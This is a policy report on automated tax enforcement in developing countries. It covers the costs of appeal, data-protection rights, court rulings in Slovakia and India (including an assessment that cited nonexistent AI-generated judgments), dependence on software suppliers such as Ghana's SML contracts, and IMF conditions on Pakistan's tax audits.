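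0.6 × *B* = 0.15 × *B* + 400,000,

which gives a bill of about 889,000. Abolishing the deposit would lower this only to about 667,000. If the deposit stayed but the fee fell to 100,000, the threshold would drop to about 222,000. For small bills, cheap advice matters more than the deposit.

The interest that the table counts as a cost of appealing is an extra cost mainly for taxpayers who would otherwise pay in instalments or not at all. A taxpayer who pays immediately needs money for the whole bill, not just 30% of it, so appealing can even save interest by comparison. A small appeal still isn't financially worthwhile, because the fee alone is more than the expected saving.

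A two-year wait is long for Uganda, but not extreme. Disputes there take ten months on average, according to the Auditor General's 2025 report, cited in Sanyu FM's *UGX 1.5 Trillion Locked in Tax Appeals*. However, 59 cases had been pending for more than 20 months, and appeals to the higher courts add further time. The number of pending cases rose from 169 in 2022/23 to 476 in 2024/25, while the tribunal's budget stayed at 7.7 billion shillings. A system that produced thousands of bills could overwhelm the tribunal even if few recipients appealed. Businge reports loan rates of 18% to 21% a year, somewhat lower than in the example.

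The calculation also shows how a software error can go uncorrected even when every firm it affects has a good case. Suppose a faulty model bills 475 honest firms 500,000 each, or 237.5 million in all. No firm gains by appealing alone, so the tribunal may never hear of the fault, and the authority may take the lack of appeals as a sign that the bills are right. A single test case ended Robodebt's averaging, and if these firms could share one for the same adviser's fee, each would pay about 840.

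Some taxpayers can't contest a decision even if they are willing to pay to do so. A trader who can't borrow can't pay a deposit, however good her case. A charity may hold only donations restricted to other purposes, so paying the deposit could break its grant agreements. Someone who never received the notice may miss the deadline for objecting, and must then persuade an official or a tribunal to extend it.

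### Why authorities restrict appeals

Tax authorities worry that taxpayers appeal to delay payment. If an appeal suspended the whole bill without interest, a firm certain to lose could delay paying 10 million for two years. At a borrowing rate of 25%, the delay would be worth 5 million, far more than the adviser's fee. Meanwhile, the firm might also move its money out of reach, and a shell firm could disappear.

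Taxpayers brought 410 new cases worth 656 billion shillings (roughly $180 million) to Uganda's Tax Appeals Tribunal in the year to June 2025, Businge reports. By September the backlog was worth more than 1.3 trillion shillings (Kasule, 2025, *Tax Appeals Tribunal case backlog locks up sh1.3 trillion*). A government that can't collect while cases are pending may have to borrow or delay its own payments.

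But a deposit is a poor way to discourage delay. With 30% paid, the firm above still keeps 7 million for two years, which is worth 3.5 million. Charging interest on unpaid tax at the firm's own borrowing rate would remove that gain without stopping a poor taxpayer from being heard. Uganda already charges interest while an objection is pending, and its Supreme Court has confirmed this, according to *Uganda's tax interest regime under scrutiny* (Karugaba and Turinawe, 2026). Interest doesn't help against a firm that disappears, but an authority could ask a judge to order security from particular taxpayers instead of demanding a deposit from everyone.

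The authority's settlements also weaken the argument that most appeals are frivolous. In disputes that ended by agreement, the authority gave up 70% of the tax it had first assessed, so a 30% deposit was about as large as the entire tax finally due. These figures cover only disputes that settled, and the authority may have compromised on some correct bills to avoid a long case. They are still a good reason to let the tribunal decide whether a deposit is fair, as the tribunal has recommended.

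### Data-protection law and the right to reasons

A taxpayer who doesn't know how software reached a figure may try to use data-protection law, because many such laws limit decisions that software makes without human involvement. Ghana passed a Data Protection Act in 2012, Kenya in 2019 and Nigeria in 2023. Senegal's law on personal data dates from 2008, and South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act from 2013.

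| Country | What the law gives a person | Limit in tax cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Written notice of an automated decision, and a right to ask for a new one | Exempts processing needed in the public interest |
| Nigeria | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Another law can authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards |
| Ghana | A right to have an automated decision reconsidered | Exempts the assessment and collection of tax |
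| Senegal | A ban on decisions with legal effects based only on automated profiling | Covers only software that profiles a person |
| South Africa | A similar ban, covering companies as well as people | Another law or a code of conduct can authorise such decisions if it protects the person |

Ghanaian customs officers can raise the value that Publican AI produces but can't lower it. European guidance treats a decision as automated if a human's part in it is a mere formality, and an importer could argue that this describes the officer's role. Ghana's tax exemption would probably defeat that argument. Kenya's government proposed an exemption for tax collection in the Finance Bill of 2024, but withdrew the bill after mass protests.

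Regulators have mostly enforced these laws on other matters. In 2023, Kenya's data commissioner fined a digital lender, a restaurant and a school, and South Africa's regulator fined the justice department 5 million rand in a case that began with a security breach. There is no prominent case in any of the five countries of a taxpayer using these rules to overturn an automated bill.

European experience suggests that rights against automated decisions would be hard to use even with an active regulator. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts such decisions, but Nezhad Nisi and colleagues find that tax authorities can avoid this restriction in several ways. An inspector usually makes the final choice to audit, so the decision isn't fully automated. National law can authorise automation, and governments may restrict people's rights where this is necessary to protect taxation. German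 law forbids publishing details of risk systems if this could endanger the lawful collection of tax. The regulation also doesn't protect companies, so the owner of an incorporated shop may have fewer rights than a neighbour who trades in her own name.

Owens, Stern and colleagues write in *AI Governance and Taxpayers’ Rights in a Digital Age* that the EU's newer AI Act adds little because it doesn't class tax authorities' administrative systems as high-risk. They point instead to Convention 108+, a data-protection treaty that states outside Europe can join. It gives people a right to have their views considered before software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Mauritius has ratified the treaty, and Cabo Verde and Tunisia have signed it.

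Ordinary administrative law may be more useful to a taxpayer than rules specific to automated decisions. The constitutions of Kenya and South Africa give people a right to written reasons when an official decision harms their rights. A taxpayer who relies on that right doesn't need to prove that the decision was automated.

Taxpayer charters, in which an authority promises clear explanations, are less reliable. *Balancing innovation and integrity* (Guglyuvatyy, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found charters or similar documents in 58% of the jurisdictions it covered, but only 47% made them legally binding. A right to reasons also depends on staff who can give them, and Australia's tax office has acknowledged that its staff are becoming less able to explain the results of its AI systems.

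### Slovakia's ruling on risk profiling

In Slovakia, opponents of a tax system challenged the whole system instead of a single tax bill. Every sole trader and company had to send each sales receipt to a central database, eKasa, in real time. According to Husovec's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*, the tax authority combined the receipts with other data to produce risk profiles of all companies, using a system it had not identified. The law also provided for receipts to include a unique buyer identifier, so the database could have linked purchases to particular people.

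According to a commentary from the University of Antwerp, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the profiling and the buyer identifier were incompatible with the principle of legality and the rights to privacy and data protection. The court did not prohibit risk scores, but it required a clear basis in law, enough openness for people to understand how the system affects them, a way for individuals to protect themselves against errors, and outside supervision.

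The ruling resembles the Dutch judgment against SyRI but concerns tax directly. It also shows how people can contest selection for audit. Because a group of members of parliament brought the case, no trader had to prove that a secret score had singled them out, which few could have done. Where a constitution doesn't let members of parliament bring such a case, an ombudsman or a trade association might be able to.

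Slovakia continued to use automated risk assessment after the ruling. Jancat's *Automation of processes* lists eKasa among the systems that the tax administration still uses, along with AIS-R, a machine-learning algorithm that assesses the risk of VAT fraud.

### India's faceless assessments

India's "faceless" system, which began in 2019, is meant to keep taxpayers and officials apart. Software assigns an income tax case to an officer who may be in another city. The taxpayer doesn't know who the officer is and sends documents through a website. This makes bribery harder, but it also makes misunderstandings harder to sort out in a short conversation.

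Indian courts have required remote procedures to be fair. In *Bharat Aluminium* (2022), the Delhi High Court held that the authority must grant a hearing when a taxpayer asks for one, although the law said only that it "may" do so. The hearing can take place by video, so the officer and the taxpayer don't have to meet in person.

A human officer decides these cases, but software can still introduce errors into the order. The best-known example is the Bombay High Court's *KMG Wires (P.) Ltd. v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2025). The authority had assessed the company's income at 279.1 million rupees, according to TaxHeal's *Use of AI to Issue Income Tax Notice* (2025). The officer rejected some of the company's purchases on the grounds that the supplier had not answered a letter, although the supplier had sent a detailed reply with documents confirming the sale. The officer also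 cited nonexistent court judgments to justify other additions to the company's income.

On 6 October 2025 the court quashed the assessment and sent the case back for a new decision. It warned officials to check AI results before relying on them, as ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* reports. The court's other findings may help more taxpayers than its finding on the invented judgments. An officer who ignores a timely reply makes a serious procedural error. The authority must also show the taxpayer the calculation behind a proposed increase before imposing the increase, and a final bill can't include an issue that no earlier notice raised.

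KMG Wires got its ruling about seven months after the assessment. It had lawyers who could go straight to the High Court while also filing an ordinary appeal to avoid missing the deadline. A shopkeeper who received the same order might never have checked whether the judgments cited in it were real.

Appeal bodies can also make such mistakes. In December 2024, the Bengaluru bench of India's income tax tribunal cited judgments that did not exist in a ruling against a trust called Buckeye. The tribunal soon withdrew the ruling and ordered a new hearing.

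## Who supplies and controls the software and the data

A successful appeal cancels one taxpayer's bill, but preventing the same error in later bills requires a change to the software, which often only an outside company can make. This is an example of vendor dependence, in which a tax authority can't run, inspect, change or replace a system without its supplier.

### Six things an authority may not control

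Source code is the program as programmers write it. An authority without it may be able to keep using the software after the supplier leaves, but can't alter it. Senegal's tax administration had this problem with a property tax application from a foreign company, according to *Developing and adopting new digital tools for property tax reform in Dakar*, an article from the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), a research centre. A 2012 reform introduced a national system of unique land-registry numbers, but the administration couldn't add them to the application without a costly new contract. It also couldn't easily adjust the application when tax law changed.

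A trained model is a separate file from the code. It contains what the software learned from past cases, and it comes with a threshold, the score above which the system flags a taxpayer. If a supplier lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the list of flagged firms might grow from 300 to 900, and inspectors would see the longer list but not the reason for it. An authority that loses the model can't recalculate an old score when a taxpayer challenges it two years later. Uganda's tax tribunal can demand documents the authority holds, but that may not help if only the supplier has the model. A rule-based score like Senegal's avoids this problem because an official can retype the formula into a spreadsheet.

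The data format determines whether the tax authority can move its records to another supplier's system. A new supplier may be unable to use the database if nobody can explain its codes, such as "C17" for an amended return. The authority also needs past returns and audit results to train a replacement model.

A supplier that hosts the system, controlling both the computers that run it and the passwords to them, can cut off the authority in an afternoon. Losing access would be a nuisance if the software only drew up a yearly audit list, but it could stop a port if customs needed the software to clear every shipment. Some systems can run without a supplier's servers. The code for the Senegal audit study runs in about five hours on a computer with an ordinary laptop processor, according to Brockmeyer and colleagues.

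Tax authorities can keep a copy of the code more easily than they can keep the staff who maintain it. In Mali, losing a few key IT employees could jeopardise the national tax software, according to *SIGTAS*, Global Affairs Canada's account of a project it funded. Private companies and aid agencies in the capital compete for the same people. If these employees leave, the tax authority may have to go back to the supplier for work it had learned to do itself.

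The contract determines what the authority can demand from the supplier when the relationship ends. Without a handover clause, the supplier may not have to help move the records, and without a termination clause, the authority may have to keep paying for a system it no longer wants.

### Building, buying, accepting aid or granting a concession

Mittra and colleagues report that 73% of respondents to the July 2025 survey of Commonwealth tax administrations combined their own work with a supplier's. Of the respondents, 27% had a specialised AI or big data team, and another 33% planned one. Few authorities completed the survey, and these percentages would fit 11, 4 and 5 authorities out of 15. The questions about suppliers and teams were separate, so an authority with its own team may still use a supplier.

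| Route | Example | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Senegal's data lab | Staff can change the system | A few people leave |
| Off the shelf | SIGTAS | Many countries share the development cost | The supplier controls changes |
| Donor-supplied | SIGTAS in Mali | Little money needed at first | Aid stops |
| Private concession | African customs project | The company raises the finance | Long commitment |

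Senegal's tax administration set up its data lab with researchers in 2015. Six data scientists digitised paper filings and worked on audit selection, evasion detection and the property tax. Mittra and colleagues credit the lab with producing a guide to the administration's data and finding anomalies that the administration is gradually introducing checks to catch. The lab also made large-scale cross-checking of declarations possible. This is good evidence that a small team can make records more usable, though audits selected by the risk score tested in Senegal uncovered less evasion than those inspectors chose themselves.

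The lab didn't replace the administration's main software. The tax records for the audit study came as spreadsheets from SIGTAS, a commercial tax management system, and the customs and treasury records came in separate files. An authority can therefore build its own score on top of commercial software if it can export the data.

SIGTAS comes from a Canadian company, now called Cowater-Sogema, and more than 28 countries use it, according to Cowater. Its West African users include Mali, Burkina Faso, Benin and Senegal. A shared system can help neighbouring tax offices exchange information and learn from one another. But a company with dozens of customers may give low priority to a feature that only one small country needs, or charge a lot extra for it.

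Mali got the same software through aid. Canada's support began in 1997, with a first phase worth Can$20 million and a second, from 2011, worth Can$18 million. The project put three versions of SIGTAS into service, and the number of tax officers using it rose from 50 in 1999 to just over 800 in 2015. The third version manages more than 97% of the country's tax revenue. Global Affairs Canada intends praise when it writes that it is "no longer possible to imagine tax administration without SIGTAS", but the statement also describes dependence on the software.

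Aid can stop when a state is least able to replace it. During Mali's crisis of 2012 and 2013, donors suspended most public development aid, and technical support projects stalled or stopped, while the state's resources fell by 30%. Mali had promised a special budget line for the software's recurring costs, which is a sensible precaution but works only if the state has the money to fund it.

Donors' procedures also affect how tax authorities adopt software. For *ICT and Tax Administration in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Occhiali, Akol and Kargbo (2022) interviewed officials in Uganda and Sierra Leone about integrated tax systems. They found that the timing of donor payments, donors' procurement rules and the quality of old records all affected adoption. If a grant expired in December but cleaning the old records would take until June, for example, an authority would have a reason to switch on the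 new system with the errors still in it.

African Century's blog post *ICT bait and switch on Africa by international organisation* describes officials at a tax conference complaining about aid that came with pre-approved consultants who owned the software. The account is secondhand and doesn't show how common such terms are.

The policy briefing *Using Local IT Solutions to Improve Local Government Tax Reform* favours local private developers, who often use open-source code. It argues that international systems tend to be costly and badly suited to local needs, and that donors' own systems may not last.

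Dakar's experience supports this only in part. For the property census in which Knebelmann and colleagues ran their experiment, the tax administration and researchers worked with a local company, Groupe Idyal. Its developers could meet officials daily and had a strong motive to win further government work. Senegal had escaped another supplier's prices, but the project now depended on Groupe Idyal's cash flow. Other clients paid the company late, and it ran so short of cash that it had to pause development several times.

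ATAF, the forum of African tax administrations, says the choice between buying and building software should be strategic and fit the administration's broader aims. An authority can make this choice separately for each part of its system. It might buy the software that records returns, which changes slowly and is similar to what neighbouring authorities use, and keep the audit score in-house, because changing its weights affects who gets inspected.

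### Ghana's contracts with Strategic Mobilisation

Ghana's agreements with Strategic Mobilisation Ghana Limited (SML) show how a supplier's pay can stop reflecting the work it does. The agreements, which did not involve AI, were for "revenue assurance", meaning checks that the state receives the tax due on goods such as fuel. SML was to audit transactions, verify import prices and measure fuel sold within Ghana. Later agreements extended the work to oil production and minerals.

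SML's fee for fuel originally rose with the number of litres. To illustrate with invented figures what such a fee rewards, suppose depots sell 400 million litres a month, the supplier gets 0.05 cedis a litre, and the tax is 2 cedis a litre.

| | Litres | Tax | Supplier's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales that depots report anyway | 400 million | 800 million cedis | 20 million cedis |
| Hidden sales that the supplier finds | 10 million | 20 million cedis | 0.5 million cedis |

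The supplier earns 20 million cedis even if it finds no hidden fuel. If it finds all of it, the supplier earns only half a million more, and the state gains 20 million in tax but pays 20.5 million in fees.

Paying the supplier a percentage of the extra tax would tie its pay more closely to results, but someone has to estimate what the state would have collected anyway. If fuel sales grew by 5% because people bought more cars, tax would rise by 40 million cedis, and a supplier with a 20% share could claim 8 million for growth it had not caused. With software that values goods, such as Publican AI, a percentage fee can also reward the supplier for overcharging taxpayers.

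Three journalists from The Fourth Estate, a Ghanaian investigative newsroom, complained to the special prosecutor about the SML contracts in December 2023. President Akufo-Addo appointed the accounting firm KPMG to audit them on 29 December, according to the Office of the Special Prosecutor, and the government suspended the services in early January.

The president's office published KPMG's main findings in April 2024. KPMG found that SML had only partly delivered the transaction audits and price checks, but that the fuel monitoring was needed. It associated the monitoring with an extra 1.7 billion litres of fuel and 2.45 billion cedis in tax. The increase is hard to attribute to SML alone, since fuel sales can grow for other reasons. KPMG also found that the state had paid SML about 1.06 billion cedis since 2018.

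Mensah reported in *Akufo-Addo orders termination of audit service to GRA by SML* that Akufo-Addo ended SML's services for oil production and minerals. He told the finance ministry and the revenue authority to assess technical need and value for money before introducing such services, which a government would normally do before signing a contract. He also called for a fixed fee for fuel monitoring and a review of the clauses on intellectual property, termination and expected service.

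An addendum of November 2024 introduced the fixed fee. It was the cedi equivalent of $1.43 million a month, or about $17 million a year, according to Ghanaian Times' *OSP splits SML case, re-arrests six accused* (2026). The special prosecutor says that converting the payment from dollars to cedis disguised its true cost. Under a fixed fee, a supplier no longer earns more when fuel sales grow, but it receives the same money when its meters are broken, so someone still has to check them. The authority has paid SML nothing since December 2024 because of the investigation.

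On 31 October 2025 Akufo-Addo's successor, President Mahama, ordered an end to all SML's contracts with the ministry and the authority. Prosecutors filed 78 charges against the company and seven people on 18 November, according to Ghana News Agency's *SML trial adjourned to July 30* (2026). The accused include former finance minister Ken Ofori-Atta and two former heads of the revenue authority.

The Office of the Special Prosecutor's *Strategic Mobilization Ghana Limited/Ghana Revenue Authority* alleges that there was no genuine need for SML, that officials skipped the required approvals from parliament and the procurement authority, and that nobody had set up a system to verify the work. Payments allegedly ran on "automatic mode", regardless of performance. Prosecutors also say that the accused falsely presented SML as the only company in the world with patented and proven technology for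 some of the work. In software procurement, an official who accepts such a claim has an excuse not to invite other bids.

Prosecutors put the loss at 1.436 billion cedis, which is more than KPMG's total for payments up to early 2024. They therefore seem to regard the services as almost worthless, although KPMG saw some benefit in them. Prosecutors also allege that the accused intended the state to pay SML a further $2.8 billion over five years, or about $560 million a year. YEN.com.gh's *Mahama Orders Termination of Shady SML Contracts With Government* reports that SML disputed an earlier, widely reported figure of $100 million a year. The courts have not decided between these accounts.

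The trial stopped in April 2026, after the High Court challenged the special prosecutor's powers, and could resume only once the Supreme Court had confirmed them, according to Rainbow Radio's *OSP corruption trials resume after Supreme Court confirms mandate* (2026). On 1 December prosecutors withdrew the charges against five people and the company to try them separately from Ofori-Atta and his former chief of staff, who are in the United States. They then re-arrested the accused to face the same charges, as Graphic Online's *OSP splits SML case to prosecute Ken Ofori-Atta, Ernest Darko Akore separate* (2026) reports. Ofori-Atta is contesting his extradition. All the accused who have appeared in court have pleaded not guilty.

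The state paid SML for years before KPMG examined whether the services were worth the money, and it ordered that audit only after journalists exposed the contracts. The ministry and the authority had the best access to SML's results, but officials who have approved a contract have little reason to look for evidence that it was a mistake.

### A 20-year customs concession

In a concession, a company finances and runs a system and recovers its money over many years. The secretariat of the African Continental Free Trade Area, a trade agreement among African Union members, has signed a customs concession with Bergmans Security Consultants and Supplies Limited. It runs for 20 years and is worth $3.1 billion, according to B&FT's *AfCFTA Secretariat, Bergmans sign US$3.1bn deal to modernise Africa’s Customs Systems* (2026). News Ghana's *AfCFTA Signs 20 Year Deal To Digitise African Customs*, which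 identifies Bergmans as a Nigerian firm, reported the award in early July. B&FT dates a memorandum of understanding to July and reported the concession agreement in August.

The project includes scanners, cargo tracking, border posts, data centres, data analytics and risk management systems. One supplier could therefore provide the software that selects shipments for inspection, the computers it runs on and the scanners used to inspect them. An authority unhappy with the risk scores might find it hard to replace the software without disrupting everything else.

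Bergmans is to raise the finance, which appeals to governments that can't borrow cheaply. Spread evenly over 20 years, $3.1 billion is $155 million a year, and the company will also have to cover its interest and make a profit. The money will most likely come from governments or from fees on trade. If it comes from a fee on each shipment, Bergmans will earn more as trade grows, regardless of how good its risk scores are.

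A 20-year term is also long for software. A customs office that signed such a deal in 2007 would still be bound by it now. The agreement would need a way to replace outdated models and set the price of replacing them.

Accountability could also be difficult, because the secretariat signed the agreement, Bergmans will supply the system and national customs officers will use it. If the software wrongly holds an importer's goods, the importer may not be able to tell which of the three can correct the mistake. But the parties still have to work out how the project will operate in each country, so national authorities can still negotiate terms on data, appeals and exit before they depend on the system.

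### Why an authority might still want a supplier

A tax authority that does not buy a system will often have none. Mittra and colleagues list six kinds of specialist that a data unit may need, from data engineers to someone responsible for ethics and compliance. They consider outside suppliers a pragmatic choice where talent is scarce, because suppliers bring specialised knowledge and speed. A company that serves 28 countries can keep an expert busy on a problem that each country faces once every few years, while no single small authority could afford to employ an expert for it.

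Suppliers can also train an authority's own staff. In Mali, the project created a team of 20 trainers and 75 "super-users" who knew the software well enough to help their colleagues. An in-house team with no outside contact might have learned more slowly.

Another argument for outside suppliers is that local officials find them harder to influence. A tax official can more easily ask a colleague to remove a friend's firm from an audit list than ask a foreign company that records every change and has a reputation to protect in other countries. This could be an advantage where senior officials routinely protect favoured firms.

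But the same company relies on someone in the government to renew its contract, and may be reluctant to offend that person. The allegations in the SML case concern favouritism in awarding and keeping the contracts. Bringing in a supplier may only shift interference from choosing whom to audit to awarding contracts, where one favour can cost far more. An outside supplier offers better protection if the change records also go to someone with no say in renewing its contract, such as the national auditor.

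### Clauses that limit dependence

An authority can negotiate a clause for each thing it might otherwise fail to control.

| What the authority needs | Contract clause |
|---|---|
| Source code | A complete copy with every update, and the right to modify it |
| Model and thresholds | Every version used on a taxpayer, with a dated record of threshold changes |
| Data | Regular exports in a common format, with an explanation of every field |
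| Hosting | Administrator passwords, and backups on the authority's own machines |
| Staff | Training for named employees, who must complete an update by themselves |
| A way out | Termination without a large penalty, and a paid handover period |

A supplier may refuse to hand over code that it sells to many countries. A common compromise is escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy and releases it to the tax authority if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the software. Escrow does not prevent the supplier from charging too much for changes, so the contract also needs a price list for routine work, such as adding a tax rate or a field on a form.

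Senegal's property tax software is the best evidence that an authority can get better terms. After its trouble with the foreign supplier, the project asked Groupe Idyal to share all the source code with the administration. The new application also lets an administrator change tax rates and valuation methods without a programmer. This may be more useful day to day than having the source code, because tax rates change more often than suppliers do.

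Senegal negotiated before development began, with researchers involved and with a local company that wanted future work. A small authority would have less influence over a large foreign company, and even less once that company's system held all the authority's records. Several SIGTAS customers could perhaps ask for the same clause together, since a supplier would find it harder to refuse four neighbouring countries than one.

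An authority can also change the terms later, as Ghana did when it replaced SML's variable fee for fuel with a fixed one. But Ghana made this change more than four years after the fuel monitoring began, and only after a public scandal and an audit that the president had ordered.

ICTD recommends that initial contracts specify deadlines, the consequences of delay and the client's duties, such as how officials will report test results. The Dakar project needed more than a dozen half-day meetings to settle how the tax process should work, and ICTD advises doing much of this before hiring a developer. An authority that can't describe its own procedure will pay a supplier to guess at it and later to fix the mistakes.

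Owning the code is of little use to a tax authority if nobody there works with it. Moore (2020), in *What is Wrong with African Tax Administration?*, argues that policymakers should pay at least as much attention to how authorities use digital technology as to new investments in it. An authority could require its own employees to make the first change to the tax rates in the software after the launch, so that it finds out whether they can do it while the supplier is still under contract to help.

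## What the IMF and the World Bank require and finance

Governments often buy or build enforcement software while promising reforms to a lender. The IMF lends to governments running short of foreign currency, and the World Bank mostly finances longer-term development. A government that ignores a request from either lender may lose a billion dollars, a few million, or nothing, though news reports tend to call all such requests requirements.

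### Four ways lenders influence tax administration

The IMF pays out most loans in instalments, and its Executive Board reviews the programme before releasing the next one. The IMF describes two kinds of binding loan condition. A prior action is a step the government must take before the Board approves the loan or completes a review. A quantitative performance criterion is a number the government must reach by a set date, such as a minimum level of reserves. The Board can waive a missed criterion if it believes the programme will still succeed.

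Pakistan has received such leniency under the roughly $7 billion programme that the IMF approved in September 2024. The government fell 1 billion rupees (about $3.6 million) short of a minimum for cash transfers to poor families, according to Profit's *Pakistan on track to meet IMF benchmarks* (2026). The papers for the programme's second review (IMF, 2025) included a request to waive a missed criterion, and the programme continued.

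A structural benchmark is a reform that the government agrees to complete by a set date under an IMF programme. A government that misses one needs no waiver, but the Board considers the miss when judging the programme as a whole. The IMF had abolished a stricter category for such reforms, structural performance criteria, by the time its Independent Evaluation Office published *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018). Pakistan had a standing benchmark against tax amnesties and new tax breaks. The IMF's *Pakistan Third Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2026) marks it "not met", yet the Board completed that review in May 2026 and released about $1.1 billion.

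The World Bank often releases part of a loan only after someone has verified an agreed result. Suppose $20 million of a loan depends on a tax authority selecting at least half of its audits with a risk system. If the authority reaches 45%, it may get nothing or, if the agreement allows proportional payment, $18 million. It can usually keep trying to reach the target until the project closes. The rest of the loan doesn't normally depend on this result.

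Advice includes training, visits by experts and published manuals. A government can ignore it without losing any money under the loan agreement.

| Channel | Example | If the government misses or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding condition | Minimum tax revenue by a set date | No payment without a waiver |
| Structural benchmark | A new audit policy by a set date | The Board weighs it with everything else |
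| Payment tied to results | Money for each verified result | The government loses that part of the money |
| Advice | A manual on using AI | No formal penalty |

A reform that begins with the IMF's technical support can later become a condition. The news site Nukta reported that Pakistan's tax authority agreed to draw up a reform plan with such support, and carrying out at least three parts of the plan became a structural benchmark. A benchmark can also become binding. Pakistan did not publish an assessment of its governance and corruption by August 2025, so publication became a prior action for the second review. The newspaper Dawn counted 11 missed commitments at that review, and two repeated ones became prior actions. Officials may therefore treat the IMF's advice as something that could become a condition.

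### Pakistan's commitments on audits

Pakistan's Federal Board of Revenue (FBR), which collects national taxes, has made commitments to the IMF on audit selection, invoice data and the amount of revenue it raises, through different channels.

| Commitment | Channel | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance risk management in large taxpayer offices, by December 2024 | Structural benchmark, met | Risk-based enforcement in general |
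| Three parts of the FBR's reform plan, by March 2026 | Structural benchmark, met | New audit process, digital invoices, production monitoring |
| Audit manual and central case selection, by August 2026 | Structural benchmark | Risk-based selection |
| Net revenue of 7,022 billion rupees, by December 2026 | Performance criterion | Revenue only |
| Collection of 322 billion rupees after court rulings | Prior action | Revenue only |

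Compliance risk management means deciding which taxpayers are most likely to break the rules and focusing checks on them. Under the process the FBR introduced by March 2026, "all audit cases will be high risk cases identified through CRM", its compliance risk management system. Local commissioners assign the cases to officers and can reject a case only for documented reasons, such as a recent audit or a pending legal challenge.

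The August benchmark goes further by "centralizing the audit case selection process via administrative prioritization". The FBR promised to publish its audit policy, which must also cover tips from outsiders. A committee is to send senior officials a monthly report on local offices that don't follow up on high-risk cases. The IMF says the purpose is to treat taxpayers even-handedly across regions and industries.

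These commitments require a system that identifies risky taxpayers but don't specify how, so either a trained model or a formula like Senegal's would satisfy them. They are still stricter than Senegal's experiment, in which inspectors didn't open many of the cases selected by the score. A Pakistani officer who skipped such a case would have to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval.

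The rule also lowers the quality of the data. If the FBR audits only high-risk cases, it loses random audits like those Lacoste and Farooq relied on. It could select a small share of audits at random, but the rule's wording would have to allow it.

Under the programme, the FBR also hired 431 auditors by the end of March 2026, planned to hire another 396 by June, and trained more than 150 officers to use the risk system. Nukta reported that in October 2025 the system had identified about 840 priority cases for more than 250 auditors. That is roughly three cases each, which gives an auditor time to find out if a flag is wrong.

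### Rewarding audits that end in payment

The FBR agreed to track how much extra tax each office's audited taxpayers pay within 120 days of the audit's end, and the share of each office's completed audits in which the taxpayer pays any extra tax within that time.

Counting payments is better than counting bills in one respect, because an officer gains nothing from sending a huge bill that nobody will pay. The first measure also leaves out penalties and interest, so officers can't improve it by adding fines.

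The second measure, however, counts an audit that clears an honest taxpayer as a failure. Suppose an office completes 100 audits. It clears 40 firms, 45 pay extra tax on time, and 15 contest their bills without paying. The office scores 45%. If officers persuade 10 of the 40 honest firms to pay a small bill, the score rises to 55%. Those firms may agree because an adviser would cost more than the bill. A firm that contests its bill and withholds payment lowers the score, even if the bill was wrong.

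Selecting risky cases well also raises the score, and the officers may behave properly, but the two measures don't distinguish good selection from pressure on honest firms. They also don't show whether a taxpayer who paid within 120 days later won a refund.

### Invoice data and restrictions on people who don't file

Pakistan's digital invoicing system sends sales data to the FBR and allows "automatic calculation of sales tax liability". This is closer to automated assessment than the risk system is, because it can calculate what a firm owes. About a third of sales tax filers were issuing live invoices through the system by the end of March 2026, and the FBR expected all active filers to do so by the end of July.

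The government promised to set stricter penalties for firms that don't comply and to make mistakes easier to correct. If a shopkeeper types 10,000 rupees instead of 1,000 and can't correct it, the tax calculation will repeat the error. The IMF measures progress by the value of invoices the system processes and the number of firms using it. It could also measure the share of invoices that firms later correct, which would show whether the data were reliable enough to calculate tax.

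Another recommendation, made in the IMF staff's analysis but not set as a benchmark, could affect far more people. Staff noted that the new enforcement tools mostly target people who already pay tax. They called for registering retailers faster and for giving the FBR power to limit certain high-value transactions to people who have filed an income tax return. If a land registry's software checked the tax register before recording a sale, it could block a buyer without an official reviewing the case.

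This would be a simple check, like India's block on firms that skip their payment returns. But it could wrongly stop a pensioner who had no duty to file, or a buyer whose identity number a clerk had mistyped. It would need a quick way to lift wrongful blocks, especially when the buyer could lose a deposit.

### Revenue targets and tax refunds

The IMF's guidelines on conditionality allow conditions that require a government either to reach a result or to take an action. The audit policy is an action. A minimum level of revenue is a result, so the tax authority can choose how to reach it, including in ways that harm taxpayers.

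Until now, Pakistan's IMF revenue target was only indicative, so missing it required no waiver. The FBR missed it by 139 billion rupees in September 2025 and by 329 billion in December. Rana (2026) reported in *FBR misses IMF target by Rs975b* that the shortfall was 975 billion at the end of the fiscal year in June 2026. The target becomes a performance criterion in December 2026, so Pakistan would need a waiver if the FBR missed the 7,022 billion due by the end of this month. That is 14% more than the FBR collected from July to December 2025.

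Better audits can't contribute much to this. The FBR expects the new audit process to bring in 92 billion rupees (about $330 million) over the fiscal year, or 0.6% of its annual target of 15,264 billion. It expects digital invoices to add 46 billion and the monitoring of factory output 48 billion. Even if all three forecasts are right, the measures will together bring in 1.2% of the target.

A tax authority can raise its net revenue most quickly in the last week of December by delaying refunds, because net revenue is what it collects minus what it pays back. The IMF guards against this with a ceiling on new refund arrears, which is 35 billion rupees for December 2026. Pakistan stayed well within the ceiling a year earlier. But the ceiling is an indicative target, so a country that exceeds it doesn't need a waiver, while one that misses the binding revenue minimum does. An authority that was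 60 billion rupees short of the minimum could therefore meet it by withholding 60 billion in refunds, even though this would breach the ceiling.

None of the programme's performance criteria, indicative targets, benchmarks or standing commitments concerns tax appeals. The nearest measure is the prior action to collect 322 billion rupees of disputed tax, mostly from a "super tax" on companies and high earners. This applied only after the courts had ruled for the FBR, so it didn't force anyone to pay before a hearing. Collecting a debt that a court has confirmed is reasonable, but the programme sets no matching deadline for repaying taxpayers who win and no target for how quickly the FBR must decide objections.

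A revenue condition could discourage an authority from admitting mistakes, even if nobody instructs it to hide them. An officer who cancels a wrong bill in December reduces the FBR's expected revenue in the month when the IMF measures it. Pay-first rules strengthen this incentive, since cancelling a bill may then mean returning money the authority has already counted.

### Bangladesh, Kenya and a World Bank loan

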